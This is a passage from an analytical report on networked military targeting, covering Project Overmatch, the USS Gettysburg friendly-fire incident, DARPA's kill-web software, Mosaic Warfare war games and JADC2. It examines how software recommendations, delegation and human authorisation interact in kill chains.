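where v is the target's speed, a is the age of the report and f is the flight time. Here R is 15 × (1,800 + 2,000) metres, or 57 kilometres, which makes a circle of about 10,000 square kilometres. If that sea holds one neutral vessel per 1,000 square kilometres, the circle contains about ten of them. Merchant ships normally broadcast their identity by radio, but a crew can turn the transmitter off or send false data, so a missing signal proves little.

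Even with a fresh report, the ship's position would be uncertain by 30 kilometres by the time the missile arrived. Correcting the missile's course every minute would reduce this to about 900 metres, but a sensor would have to keep the ship in view for half an hour and a link would have to reach a missile far from its launcher. With CEC, by comparison, a one-second-old radar measurement of a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is off by at most 300 metres.

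The person who authorises the strike usually has more time than the captain of a ship under missile attack, but in the example each extra minute spent checking the target's identity adds 900 metres to the radius, unless a sensor is still tracking the target. Filipoff describes a tension between wanting more information and feeling pressure to strike sooner, and sees distributing the fleet as a way to impose it on the Chinese navy. American commanders hunting Chinese ships would face it too. Filipoff also recommends overloading an enemy's sensors with decoys and false signals, which an enemy can use too.

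Filipoff points out that accurate targeting is rarely enough against a well-defended warship, because the attackers also need enough missiles to break through. If the missiles come from several ships, they should arrive together. If one ship is 500 kilometres from the target and another is 300 kilometres away, and both fire the missile in the example, the farther ship has to fire 800 seconds earlier. If the nearer ship's captain learns during those 13 minutes that the target is neutral, someone must be able to redirect or destroy the missiles already in the air. CEC coordinated ships to avoid wasting shots on the same target, whereas under DMO ships deliberately aim many shots at one target, so the officer who commits first has the oldest information.

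### Project Overmatch

Admiral Michael Gilday, then the head of the Navy, started Project Overmatch with a letter in October 2020. It became the Navy's part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control. According to *Anticipating the Future Fight* (Chen, 2026), its original purpose was to let commanders decide quickly and to make communications more resilient. By April 2023 the Navy was testing the technology with the Carl Vinson carrier strike group (Demarest, *Navy tests secret Project Overmatch tech with Carl Vinson strike group*, 2023). A year later an early version was running on three carrier strike groups and at fleet headquarters ashore. In January 2026 Chen reported that more than 80 ships were deploying with Overmatch capabilities.

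The project grew quickly because it mostly installs software on computers that ships already have, and can send some updates to ships at sea. The *2025 Year in Review* of the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), where the project has its main office, lists 432 Overmatch installations that year. That number presumably covers individual systems rather than ships, since the training team worked with only 20 ships during the year. The team trained 590 sailors on five systems. Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the fielding, acknowledged that delivering equipment ahead of the usual schedule means accepting risks, including a lack of thorough training.

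In October 2024 the United States signed an arrangement to develop the technology with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. NAVWAR described it as the project's first formal arrangement with the alliance. Each partner can place up to two people in the project office, and a Canadian had joined it by September 2025. NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025) says the shared network is meant to "close kill-chains and enable long-range fires", and announces a demonstration for the RIMPAC naval exercise of 2026. An allied ship might therefore supply the data for an American missile, or the reverse, and a common network would not resolve any differences between the two governments' rules about when to shoot.

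Most details of how Overmatch works are secret. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Navy guarded its part of the joint programme even more closely than the other services guarded theirs. But officials have said enough to distinguish three jobs that the phrase "sensors to shooters" combines: transmitting data, recommending an engagement, and carrying it out.

They have described the first job most clearly. Admiral James Kilby, then the acting head of the Navy, told reporters in April 2025 that he wanted to communicate over every radio and satellite link a ship has, with messages ranked by priority. DefenseScoop's *How the Navy's vision to enhance readiness and lethality by 2027* (2025) quotes him as saying that "the system just understands the quickest means to do that and sends that message". Rear Admiral Douglas Small, who ran Overmatch before then, called the "sensors to shooters"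 shorthand simplistic. He said that Overmatch gives weapons better targeting data, but that keeping commanders well informed is at least as important.

Chen's list of what ships receive also includes "AI-supported warfighting", and Kilby spoke of AI for automatic target recognition when praising the project's new head. Those phrases suggest that AI helps identify targets and perhaps makes recommendations. None of these officials said Overmatch fires weapons or approves shots. Even so, when links are scarce, whoever sets the routing priorities affects whether a new target or a correction to an old one arrives first.

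### The Integrated Combat System

Recommendations belong mainly to another project, the Integrated Combat System. The Navy's ships run different combat systems, a problem that had already slowed CEC. The new system would be a single set of software that could run on different hardware, and each ship would use the parts it needs. It was still a concept in February 2023, when Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the Navy's director of surface warfare, described it. He expected it to become a formal acquisition programme within two or three years, according to *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023).

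Pyle spoke of pairing "any sensor to any shooter". Under his plan, the combat systems of a group of ships would compare the ships' positions, remaining munitions and other factors, and jointly determine the best course of action, which decision aids would present to a person. The plan extends CEC's planned coordination doctrine to any group of ships with the software.

A watch officer using the aids would have less to work out but would keep much of the responsibility. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a 2023 Naval Postgraduate School study by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides the kill chain into 28 functions, with separate ones for proposing an engagement option, choosing the attack, checking the rules of engagement and issuing the order. Software of the kind Pyle described proposes options and helps the officer choose among them. Before acting on its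 advice, the officer must still be satisfied that the target is hostile and that the rules permit an attack, and must then give the order. Johnson and colleagues wanted AI to support tactical decisions without necessarily replacing the people who make them, and noted that the riskier functions often need human involvement.

A watch officer in a linked group may find it hard to refuse the software's recommendation, knowing that a refusal can leave a gap in another ship's defence. Suppose that four missiles approach two ships. The nearer ship has six interceptors left and the farther one has forty, so the software recommends that the farther ship engage all four. Its watch officer doubts the identity of one track and declines to fire at it. The nearer ship's crew must then learn of the refusal early enough to decide for themselves whether to fire. If the officer's ship were fighting alone,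 hesitating would affect only its own crew's chances.

Pyle also imagined that the decision-maker could be at fleet level, in a strike group, in an operations centre ashore or aboard a single cruiser. CEC in the 1990s left the choice of weapon with each ship. The Integrated Combat System could leave that choice with the ship or move it to a higher command, depending on who receives the recommendation and who may overrule it.

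### The loss of a fighter in the Red Sea

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired one SM-2 missile at each of two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence. Its crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing at the group.

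A year later, the Navy published a heavily redacted investigation that describes a sensor network in poor condition. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and tracks, had been deteriorating for weeks, and on the evening in question it failed for about three hours, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date IFF video and "IFF not correlating with CEC", according to a list quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The E-2D overhead had trouble with its radar, and Gettysburg kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shots because its helicopter was landing.

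The crew could locate the two jets, as the first missile showed, but did not identify them as friendly. Working IFF should have done that. The watchstanders did not know that IFF had failed. They also believed that Link 16 was working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they labelled the jets "unknown". Missing replies are evidence of an enemy only if the equipment can receive replies, so the crew's ignorance of the fault mattered as much as the fault itself.

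People approved these shots, and the captain made the decision to engage. Investigators called that decision wrong given "the totality of information available". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their verdict as "neither reasonable nor prudent" and reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The captain had little situational awareness, and the combat information centre team could not restore it. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025.

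Others in the strike group had information that might have stopped the engagement. At 23:25 GMT the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off. Command by negation did not work here, and supervisors had little time to use it. The second missile left the ship about a minute after the first, so a supervisor would have had to act within that minute to keep the second crew out of danger.

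U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes training and teamwork. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not taken part in planning that day's attack on Yemen, so its captain was surprised when strike aircraft switched to hunting drones and missiles. But the technical fault in how Aegis worked with IFF also affected other ships, and a Navy officer told TWZ that it existed "across the board". By the time of the report, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

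### If the enemy cuts the links

Faulty equipment and poor coordination caused the errors in Gettysburg's picture of the sky. Against China, a fleet would also have to expect jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites. The Congressional Research Service asks whether DMO adequately allows for this. The question is central to the concept because dispersed ships depend on links for their shared picture, for targets beyond their own sensors, and for the timing of a combined attack. A ship without links is on its own, with fewer defenders around it than in a traditional formation. Using the links can also reveal a ship's position. Kilby acknowledged that advances in networking were making it easier for adversaries to find American forces.

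The technical part of the Navy's answer is Overmatch, which offers each message several routes. If three links each work 60 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least one is available about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). But the links may not fail independently. An enemy who attacks satellites can disable several routes at once, and the surviving one may be too slow to guide a missile.

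The other part is to delegate. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, unveiled a set of Fighting Instructions on 9 February 2026, as the U.S. Naval War College reported in *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy's "Fighting Instructions"* (2026). The next day, at a conference in San Diego, Caudle said that "communications will be disrupted" and that the enemy would try to "fracture our kill chains". His remedy was mission command, in which a senior officer states the purpose and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. He wanted the fleet to work this way all the time, not only "when networks fail", and promised a framework for delegating authority to "self-organising teams", as quoted by Fabey (2026) in *West 2026*.

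This is close to Cebrowski and Garstka's self-synchronisation, except that they counted on the network to keep units informed, while Caudle wants units that can carry on when the network fails to do so. Filipoff had pointed out that a widely spread fleet can still have a heavily centralised command, and suggested letting E-2, F-35 and P-8 aircraft take over coordinating strikes when headquarters loses contact.

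Delegation gives a captain who is cut off the authority to attack, but the captain may have no recent position for anything over the horizon. Delegation therefore works better for self-defence, where a ship has its own radar, than for the long-range strikes that DMO was meant to make possible. It also relies more on the judgement of individual captains, and Gettysburg's captain fired on friendly aircraft when the ship's links had only partly failed.

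Uncrewed vessels make delegation harder still, because they have no captain aboard to use delegated authority if they lose contact. Someone has to decide before they sail what they may do alone. Caudle's plans for the fleet, described in Davis's *Caudle* (2026), combine crewed ships with uncrewed surface and underwater craft. An American carrier strike group first sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel in October 2026. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such craft if the enemy sinks the ship controlling them.

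## From kill chains to kill webs, 2014 to 2020

A kill web lets commanders combine sensors, command posts and weapons into alternative kill chains. If the enemy sinks a ship that controls uncrewed craft, for example, another ship or a headquarters ashore takes over. The US Navy brought the term into use in 2016. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, developed software to assemble these chains.

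Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, describe four stages in the evolution of kill chains:

- Self-contained units: one ship or aircraft carries out the whole chain and depends on no outside link.
- Static systems of systems: units exchange information along routes that engineers laid down in advance, so that one unit can fire at a target another has found.
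- Kill webs: the links are flexible enough for planners to choose among many combinations before an operation.
- Mosaic forces: the combinations can also change during the operation.

CEC falls between the second and third stages, because its ships could switch freely among radars but not among one another's weapons.

### Where the term came from

In May 2016 Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, who had just taken charge of requirements for all the Navy's warfare systems, asked a conference, "How do I turn a kill chain into a kill web?" According to USNI News (2016), surface ships and submarines had separate kill chains for attacking ships, and he wanted to connect the sensors and weapons in each to those in the other. Breaking Defense (2016) credited the concept to Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, and described Manazir as one of the officers who had to put it into practice. At another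 conference, according to Defense Daily, Manazir said that a shooter should automatically get the information it needs from any sensor on the network. He also admitted that carrier strike groups still had trouble getting data from the Air Force.

The Navy's kill web developed directly from CEC. Manazir wanted to build on NIFC-CA, the extension of CEC to targets over the horizon, and another admiral on the panel spoke of developing more "cooperative engagement modes". Ships move much more slowly than missiles, so less accurate data is enough to target them and more kinds of sensor can contribute.

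Other accounts of the kill web leave out CEC. In *C2, the Knowledge Base and the Kill Web*, Laird and Timperlake (2020) trace the idea to the F-22 and F-35 fighters and to ROVER, a device that let troops on the ground watch video from aircraft overhead. In one exercise, an F-22 used all its weapons, and the commander kept it in the air to pass targets to older aircraft. In Iraq and Afghanistan, controllers attached to small Army units called in aircraft that senior officers had previously allocated. In these cases, decisions moved towards the people closest to the target, whereas CEC had not changed who made them.

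Military writers often describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting (working out what the enemy is doing and why), deciding and acting. Manazir also suggested that machines observe and orient while people decide and act. Machines would then do much of the identification. DARPA's software, by contrast, took over much of the work of deciding how to attack.

### What the extra chains are worth

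Take an invented force with four sensors, three command posts and five shooters, any of which can work together. It has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 possible kill chains. Suppose that each sensor, post and shooter has a 0.5 probability of surviving an enemy attack, independently of the others. A single fixed chain needs three particular survivors, so it remains intact with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The web needs only one survivor of each type:

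P = (1 − 0.5⁴) × (1 − 0.5³) × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.79

The 60 chains share parts, so they are not independent. If they were, the probability would be 0.9997. Losing one command post breaks 20 chains, and losing all three breaks every chain. Command posts are the scarcest part here, so adding a fourth raises the probability to 0.85, while adding a sixth shooter raises it only to 0.81.

If every chain passes through one radio relay that works 70 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.79 × 0.7 ≈ 0.56, and adding more sensors, posts or shooters cannot raise it above 0.70. A second such relay that fails independently of the first brings the probability back to about 0.72. The number of possible chains is therefore a poor measure of resilience unless we also know what the chains have in common.

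The arithmetic also assumes that any surviving post has the authority to order the attack.

### DARPA's system of systems

DARPA began with aircraft, in a project called System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE). Nextgov's *Hey, Let's Integrate All Airborne Systems* (2014) described the new project in May 2014, and its writer doubted that the plan would work. DARPA's *Operating in Contested Environments* (2015) argues that advanced aircraft cost too much to buy in large numbers and take so long to develop that their electronics can be obsolete on delivery. SoSITE would spread sensors, weapons, jammers and command functions over many crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so that engineers could replace one part without redesigning the rest. The programme manager compared this to adding apps to a smartphone.

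In July 2018 Lockheed Martin (2018) announced flight tests at China Lake, California, in which a ground station, a flying test bed and other aircraft worked together. According to DARPA's *SoSITE*, the programme behind the tests aimed to connect such systems and to show that the combined force would be effective in combat and would cost an adversary more to counter than the United States spent on it. *SoSITE* lists the programme as complete.

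In August 2017 DARPA had presented a broader concept, Mosaic Warfare, in which commanders assemble a force from many small, simple parts and rearrange it as the fighting changes. Clark and colleagues, in a study DARPA sponsored, give the example of replacing a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels. They would keep large ships, because small craft lack the range and endurance for many tasks. For their war games they moved 10 per cent of projected procurement money into smaller units, enough to buy a force worth more than $100 billion.

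### How ACK builds a kill chain

A commander with hundreds of small units cannot work out every useful combination by hand. DARPA invited proposals for software to help in July 2018, as shown in HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018). DARPA's *ACK* names three obstacles. Commanders do not know what other services could offer, they have no common way to weigh a new mission against the one a unit already has, and they cannot compare many options quickly. The programme borrowed methods from online commerce:

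1. A commander states a task, such as stopping a cruise missile on its way to an airfield.
2. Software puts the request to a "capability marketplace", in which programs called virtual liaisons represent the units that might help.
3. The liaisons offer sensors, weapons or support, each at a cost that reflects what the unit would have to give up.
4. The software joins the offers into complete kill chains and ranks them.
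5. The commander chooses one, and the software sends it to the systems that will carry it out.

The table gives an invented example. A ground radar or a radar aircraft can track the missile, and fighters or a destroyer can shoot it down. The destroyer has a high penalty because it would use an interceptor reserved for defending a convoy. The score is the value of stopping the missile multiplied by the chance of success, minus the penalty.

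| Combination | Chance of success | Cost | Score if success is worth 40 | Score if success is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground radar and fighters | 0.70 | 4 | 24 | 80 |
| Ground radar and destroyer | 0.80 | 9 | 23 | 87 |
| Radar aircraft and fighters | 0.85 | 7 | 27 | 95 |
| Radar aircraft and destroyer | 0.90 | 12 | 24 | 96 |

At a value of 40 the best choice is the radar aircraft with the fighters, and at 120 it is the radar aircraft with the destroyer, even though the missile and the weapons are the same. Whoever sets the values and costs therefore makes part of the decision in advance, much as an Aegis crew does when it writes a doctrine statement. Officers from two services might once have argued over whether the convoy could spare the interceptor. With ACK, that judgment is built into a number that the commander may never examine.

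DARPA tried ACK in an Air Force demonstration from 31 August to 4 September 2020. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an air defence scenario involving cruise missiles, in which the software analysed thousands of options and recommended units and a "play", meaning a way of commanding them. After the mission commander selected the play, the software sent it to an incident management program and a fire control system. Automated messages over Link 16 then sent up fighters to intercept the missiles.

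The commander authorised several steps with one choice. In the account, the incoming objects are already known threats, so the demonstration tested pairing and coordination and shows little about identification. The account also omits how long the commander took. Development continued, and in August 2021 BAE Systems announced a further $6.5 million contract. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reports that the company's software had updated plans in real time during a live exercise as information about task progress came in.

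### How STITCHES connects unlike systems

Before units can trade services, their computers must be able to interpret one another's messages. In the 2020 demonstration, they did this using STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems), which Apogee Research developed under SoSITE. DARPA expected to rely on common standards when it announced SoSITE, but STITCHES works without a common standard.

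*STITCHES* (Fortunato, 2016) compares three ways to translate between message formats. If engineers write a separate translation for every pair, the work grows with the square of the number of formats. Fifty formats, with translation in both directions, need 50 × 49 = 2,450 translations. A universal standard reduces this to 100, one into the standard and one out of it for each format, but everyone must agree on the standard, and it is then hard to change. STITCHES lets engineers connect each new format to any one already in the collection. Fifty formats then need only 49 connections, or 98 translations, and software finds a chain of translations between any two formats.

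In Fortunato's example, a tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and a display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a translation from the tracker to the display, so the software goes through the sensor. It adds 17 to the tracker's time and subtracts 36, which makes the display's time the tracker's time minus 19. STITCHES stores formats and translations as a graph, finds such paths through it, removes redundant steps and generates the code that connects the systems. Fortunato estimated that preparing a system for STITCHES would take days, and that combining prepared systems in a new way would take hours. In his tests, the generated connections added at most about two milliseconds of delay, with security checks off and no real network between the computers.

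A translation cannot restore information that one of the formats leaves out. When Fortunato adds a radar with more detailed target signatures, older trackers can use its detections but do not receive the signatures. Identity information could be lost in the same way. Suppose one format distinguishes "unknown assumed friendly" from "unknown assumed enemy", as the CEC ships did in 1994, but a format in the middle of the chain has only "unknown". The last system would receive a valid message without the most important distinction. Translating by two different routes can also give different results, and MTEC's *Multipath verification of data transforms in a system of systems* summarises a patented method for checking whether they agree.

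Translation also does not raise data to fire-control quality. STITCHES can deliver a radar report to a weapon that was never designed to receive it, but it does not improve the report.

STITCHES outlasted the experiments. According to NDIA's *Evan Fortunato* (2023), it was being used to create operational capabilities. Garza and Quadri (2024), in *Bridging the Interoperability Gap Using Large Language Models and STITCHES*, report that it was known among engineers both for connecting anything quickly and for being too hard to use. Garza and Quadri tried having a small language model write the translations, and some of its early attempts called functions that did not exist.

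### Human command and machine control

Clark and colleagues call their proposed division of work "human command and machine control". The commander decides on the overall approach, sets the tasks, estimates the enemy's strength and chooses which units the software may use. The software then collects bids from those units, simulates possible plans and proposes one or more of them. If the commander dislikes the results, he or she changes the tasks and runs the software again. At first, staff would turn the chosen plan into orders, but later the software might do so.

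The proposal allows for broken links. Each commander controls whichever units they can contact, and the software divides a large force into groups that can communicate. Clark and colleagues argue that under ordinary mission command, a junior officer who loses contact with headquarters has no planning staff, and so may make poor decisions or fall back on tactics the enemy expects. The software would do the work of that staff. They present this as a break with network-centric warfare, which they say centralised decisions. That is a little unfair to Cebrowski and Garstka, who hoped for self-synchronisation.

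### The war games

CSBA tested the idea in three war games set in about 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. The second was a conflict with a regional power. In the third and hardest, American forces attacked a network of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider war across the Indian Ocean.

Each game compared two American teams with forces of roughly equal capability. The traditional team used a projection of current forces and wrote its own plans. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, which used a program called the Controller. INFORMS (2019) describes the Controller as a heuristic, a set of simple rules used in place of a true AI. The Controller assigned units by auction and offered three plans at a time. Players who rejected all three could not write their own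 plan, because the designers wanted to keep them from returning to familiar tactics. Each turn represented two to six hours.

The Mosaic cells planned faster and more consistently, and started more actions at once. In the third game, they reached their objectives after two of the three phases, while the traditional team was still attacking missile launchers in the final phase. The Mosaic force lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional force's.

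These results favour Mosaic Warfare, but the Mosaic team had different forces, planning software and more people, so it is hard to say why it won. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the extra people may have helped it plan more actions, and that better planning tools might have sped up the other team. The games were also based on the assumption that the necessary logistics, communications, autonomous vehicles and control software would work.

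In the third game, returning players on the traditional team left more of the detail to subordinate crews, and the gap between the teams in the number of actions narrowed. Some of the Mosaic team's advantage may therefore have come from delegation, which can be done without auction software. As losses mounted, however, the traditional team went back to detailed planning, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

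The claim that Mosaic forces would confuse the enemy remained untested. CSBA scored complexity by taking the natural logarithm of the number of possible kill chains, which gives 4.1 for the invented force with 60 chains. Mosaic forces scored much higher than traditional ones, but the enemy followed a script that only the referees could change, so there was no opposing commander to confuse. War on the Rocks reported a separate series of games in which the concept was also judged viable. DARPA helped run that series too, so it adds limited independent support.

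### Understanding the plan

The games also support a more basic objection, that a commander who picks from a list of plans built by software may no longer understand how the attack fits together, and so may approve a bad one. CSBA's players tended to accept the Controller's plans "without significant question or analysis". They also paid attention to a single score attached to each plan, although it was not a true measure of the force's capability. Clark and colleagues attribute the lack of questioning to the simplified game, which gave players little to analyse. That may be right, but then the games did not show that players could judge the plans they accepted.

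Under ACK, some of this ignorance would be deliberate. Its marketplace lets a unit offer an effect without revealing how it would produce that effect, which protects secret capabilities. A commander could then order an attack without knowing what one part of it was.

Clark and colleagues expected trust to be a problem, so they recommended that the software explain its plans and that commanders scrutinise its advice until it has a record of success. Players learned something about how the Controller worked by changing the tasks or the estimate of the enemy and watching the plans change. Some also questioned unusual plans and asked which communications a plan needed, how the units would move and work together, and how much each unit contributed.

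Commanders have also never understood every detail of the plans they order. Staff officers build plans from parts that the commander knows only in outline, and the captain of an Aegis cruiser does not check the radar's calculations. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a plan leaves a convoy exposed, and must be able to get the same kind of explanation from software. Clark and colleagues concede that machine learning makes this harder, because its predictions are difficult to trace back to the data. The number of options has also kept growing. RealClearWire (2025) describes war-gaming software at APL that would run thousands of variations of a plan, where a staff might prepare three, and calls explainability critical.

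Clark and colleagues' reply is convincing for an operation that a staff plans over several hours, as in the games, but weaker for air defence, where DARPA demonstrated ACK. Rerunning the software and reading its explanations take time, and they admit that repeated runs would give up some of the speed that Mosaic Warfare is supposed to provide. Commanders may also scrutinise the software less closely as it builds a good record, since Clark and colleagues expect them to become more willing to accept its recommendations.

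The explanations that the players requested cover how an attack would work, but not how sure anyone is that the target is hostile, which was the question that mattered most aboard Gettysburg. A commander could understand every link in a kill chain and still attack a friendly aircraft.

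## Joint All-Domain Command and Control, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the Pentagon began work on JADC2, a plan to connect all its forces in roughly the way DARPA was trying to connect a few. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (Hoehn, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, says the plan was needed because the services had built tactical networks that could not exchange data with one another, and because planning was too slow. Commanders normally planned air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but officials argued that in a future war commanders might have only hours, minutes or seconds. In 2023 the Pentagon added allies to the plan and renamed it CJADC2.

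JADC2 is not a single system, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say exactly what it costs. Hoehn cites two estimates. One analyst counted about $1.2 billion of directly related programmes in the 2022 budget. Govini, a company, put spending since 2017 at $22.5 billion, but its figure includes much that the Pentagon might not count.

### Sense, make sense, act

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into three functions. Sensing means collecting and combining data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Making sense means analysing the data, partly with AI, to understand what the enemy is doing and predict what it will do next. Acting means making a decision and sending it to the people who will carry it out. In an engagement, sensing corresponds to detection and tracking, making sense mainly to identification,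 and acting includes the choice of weapon, the authorisation and the shot.

The Pentagon expected AI to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". A senior commander would authorize subordinates in advance to take a whole set of actions, without asking again, if a certain event occurs. This resembles an Aegis doctrine statement, but applies to headquarters and units instead of one ship's computer. The summary does not specify whether a person or a program would judge that the event has happened. If a program does, it in effect activates the permission.

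Each service had its own programme. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) began as a replacement for JSTARS, an aircraft that tracks ground vehicles by radar, and in 2019 became a project to share data through a military cloud. The Army's Project Convergence was a series of experiments, and the Navy had Project Overmatch. Congress was wary of paying for a concept without firm requirements or cost estimates. For fiscal 2021 it gave ABMS $158.7 million of the $302.3 million requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022).

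### The comparison with Uber

Pentagon officials explained the goal by comparing it with Uber. Riders' and drivers' phones send their positions, and an algorithm finds the best match based on distance, travel time, the number of passengers and other factors. In JADC2, the target takes the place of the rider and the weapon that of the driver.

The comparison fits the problem that officers described in 2020. When a radar operator saw a possible threat to North America, people spent about 12 minutes on the phone working out what it was and which forces could respond. The information came together only in the mind of the colonel who had to decide. Software could do some of this work faster.

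An Uber rider wants the driver to find him. He sends his true position over a phone network that nobody is trying to destroy, and his account identifies him. An enemy commander, by contrast, hides his forces, jams the links and puts out decoys. A false request wastes a few minutes of a driver's time, while a decoy can lead the attacker to waste a scarce missile and reveal where it was launched.

One company also sets the rules for every Uber trip, whereas authority in JADC2 could be divided. An intelligence agency might control the satellite that finds a target, an Army brigade might own the nearest gun, and a third commander might be responsible for the area. Even if an algorithm finds the best weapon, someone must have the authority to order its use. Hoehn reports that analysts were asking who would have that authority across domains, since commanders traditionally receive it within a single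 domain.

Uber can also learn easily from its mistakes, because riders cancel and complain, whereas a commander may never find out after a missile strike that the match was wrong. Better pairing can even increase the harm from misidentification. Suppose 10 of every 100 supposed targets are really civilian vehicles, and better software raises the chance of destroying whatever the weapon is aimed at from 70 to 90 per cent. The force then destroys 81 real targets instead of 63, and nine civilian vehicles instead of seven. The Uber comparison describes pairing, the fourth step of an engagement, but leaves out almost everything about identification and authorisation, the steps on either side of it.

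### The Air Force trial of September 2020

After the first ABMS demonstration, in December 2019, participants complained that it had shown them the situation but given them no way to direct action. The Air Force added weapons to the second demonstration, which ran from 31 August to 3 September 2020 and included DARPA's demonstration of ACK. It involved 70 industry teams, 65 government teams, 35 military platforms and four national test ranges, according to Pope's official account, *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together*.

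The planners wrote a scenario in which a crisis with Russia led to cyberattacks, interference with satellites and finally six cruise missiles aimed at the United States. Target drones stood in for the missiles over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Radars, infrared cameras, acoustic sensors and other equipment sent data to a command centre at Joint Base Andrews, near Washington, where software combined it in one display. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test*, Air Force personnel there gave the order to fire, and an Army howitzer shot down one of the drones with a guided hypervelocity projectile. Dahlgren (2020), in *Air Force Intercepts Missile with Hypervelocity Projectile*, calls this a first for the services.

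A howitzer has no radar for tracking aircraft, so the gun crew relied on outside data, as gun crews usually do. Using such data against a target as fast as a cruise missile was new. The crew of an MQ-9 drone that fired at another target did something closer to ordinary air combat, receiving a cue from elsewhere and then finding and tracking the target themselves, as Bray explains in *ABMS Onramp 2 sees second MQ-9 AIM-9X shot*. In CEC's terms, this was cueing rather than engagement on remote data.

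Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, said that the kill chain "took seconds, not minutes", but gave no exact figure. In Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020), he said that connections among the test ranges dropped out all day, partly because of the weather, and that the AI tools for suggesting courses of action needed more work: "I would not give it the check box." The same tools impressed General Glen VanHerck, who led the command responsible for defending North America, and Roper said that VanHerck and other commanders would happily have taken them as they were. If commanders are more willing than developers to rely on a tool, someone other than the user has to decide when it is good enough.

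During a rehearsal two days earlier, some data feeds ran up to five minutes late because so much information was passing through a secret network. Programmers fixed the fault, but such a delay would make a display useless for aiming at a missile, which at 300 metres per second travels 90 kilometres in five minutes. The trial was also a limited test of identification. Participants had to tell the drones from other aircraft, but they were unlikely to meet an unexpected airliner over a test range, whereas CEC's crews in 1994 had practised under one of the country's busiest air corridors.

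### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

Later that month the Army held live-fire demonstrations at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, at the end of six weeks of work on Project Convergence 2020. C4ISRNet's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) follows one engagement from the satellite to the gun:

1. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the pictures to a ground station in Washington state.
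2. An AI program called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets.
3. The targets appeared on a map display that soldiers use to see friendly and enemy forces.
4. Another program, FIRESTORM, weighed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance and the other threats, and recommended a long-range cannon.
5. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away.

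Army officials claimed that AI had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. This time was measured from when a sensor collected the data to when a weapon received the order to engage. It did not include firing the gun, the shell's flight, or any check on what the shell had hit.

Other accounts measured the time differently. Before the demonstrations, General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, spoke of less than 20 seconds between detection and artillery fire, in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes a similar satellite-to-howitzer run that took less than a minute, including the firing. Fox News reported that developers had cut the process from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds in some cases. These figures compare a slow example of the old method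 with a fast example of the new one, so the typical improvement was probably smaller than the factor of 60 they imply.

Stars and Stripes reports that in the satellite example, no person was involved until a commander decided to strike. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, likewise said that AI found and located the targets. "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target," he said. Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements the operators sent a drone to confirm what it had identified. Operators can hardly complete such a check in 20 seconds unless the drone is already overhead.

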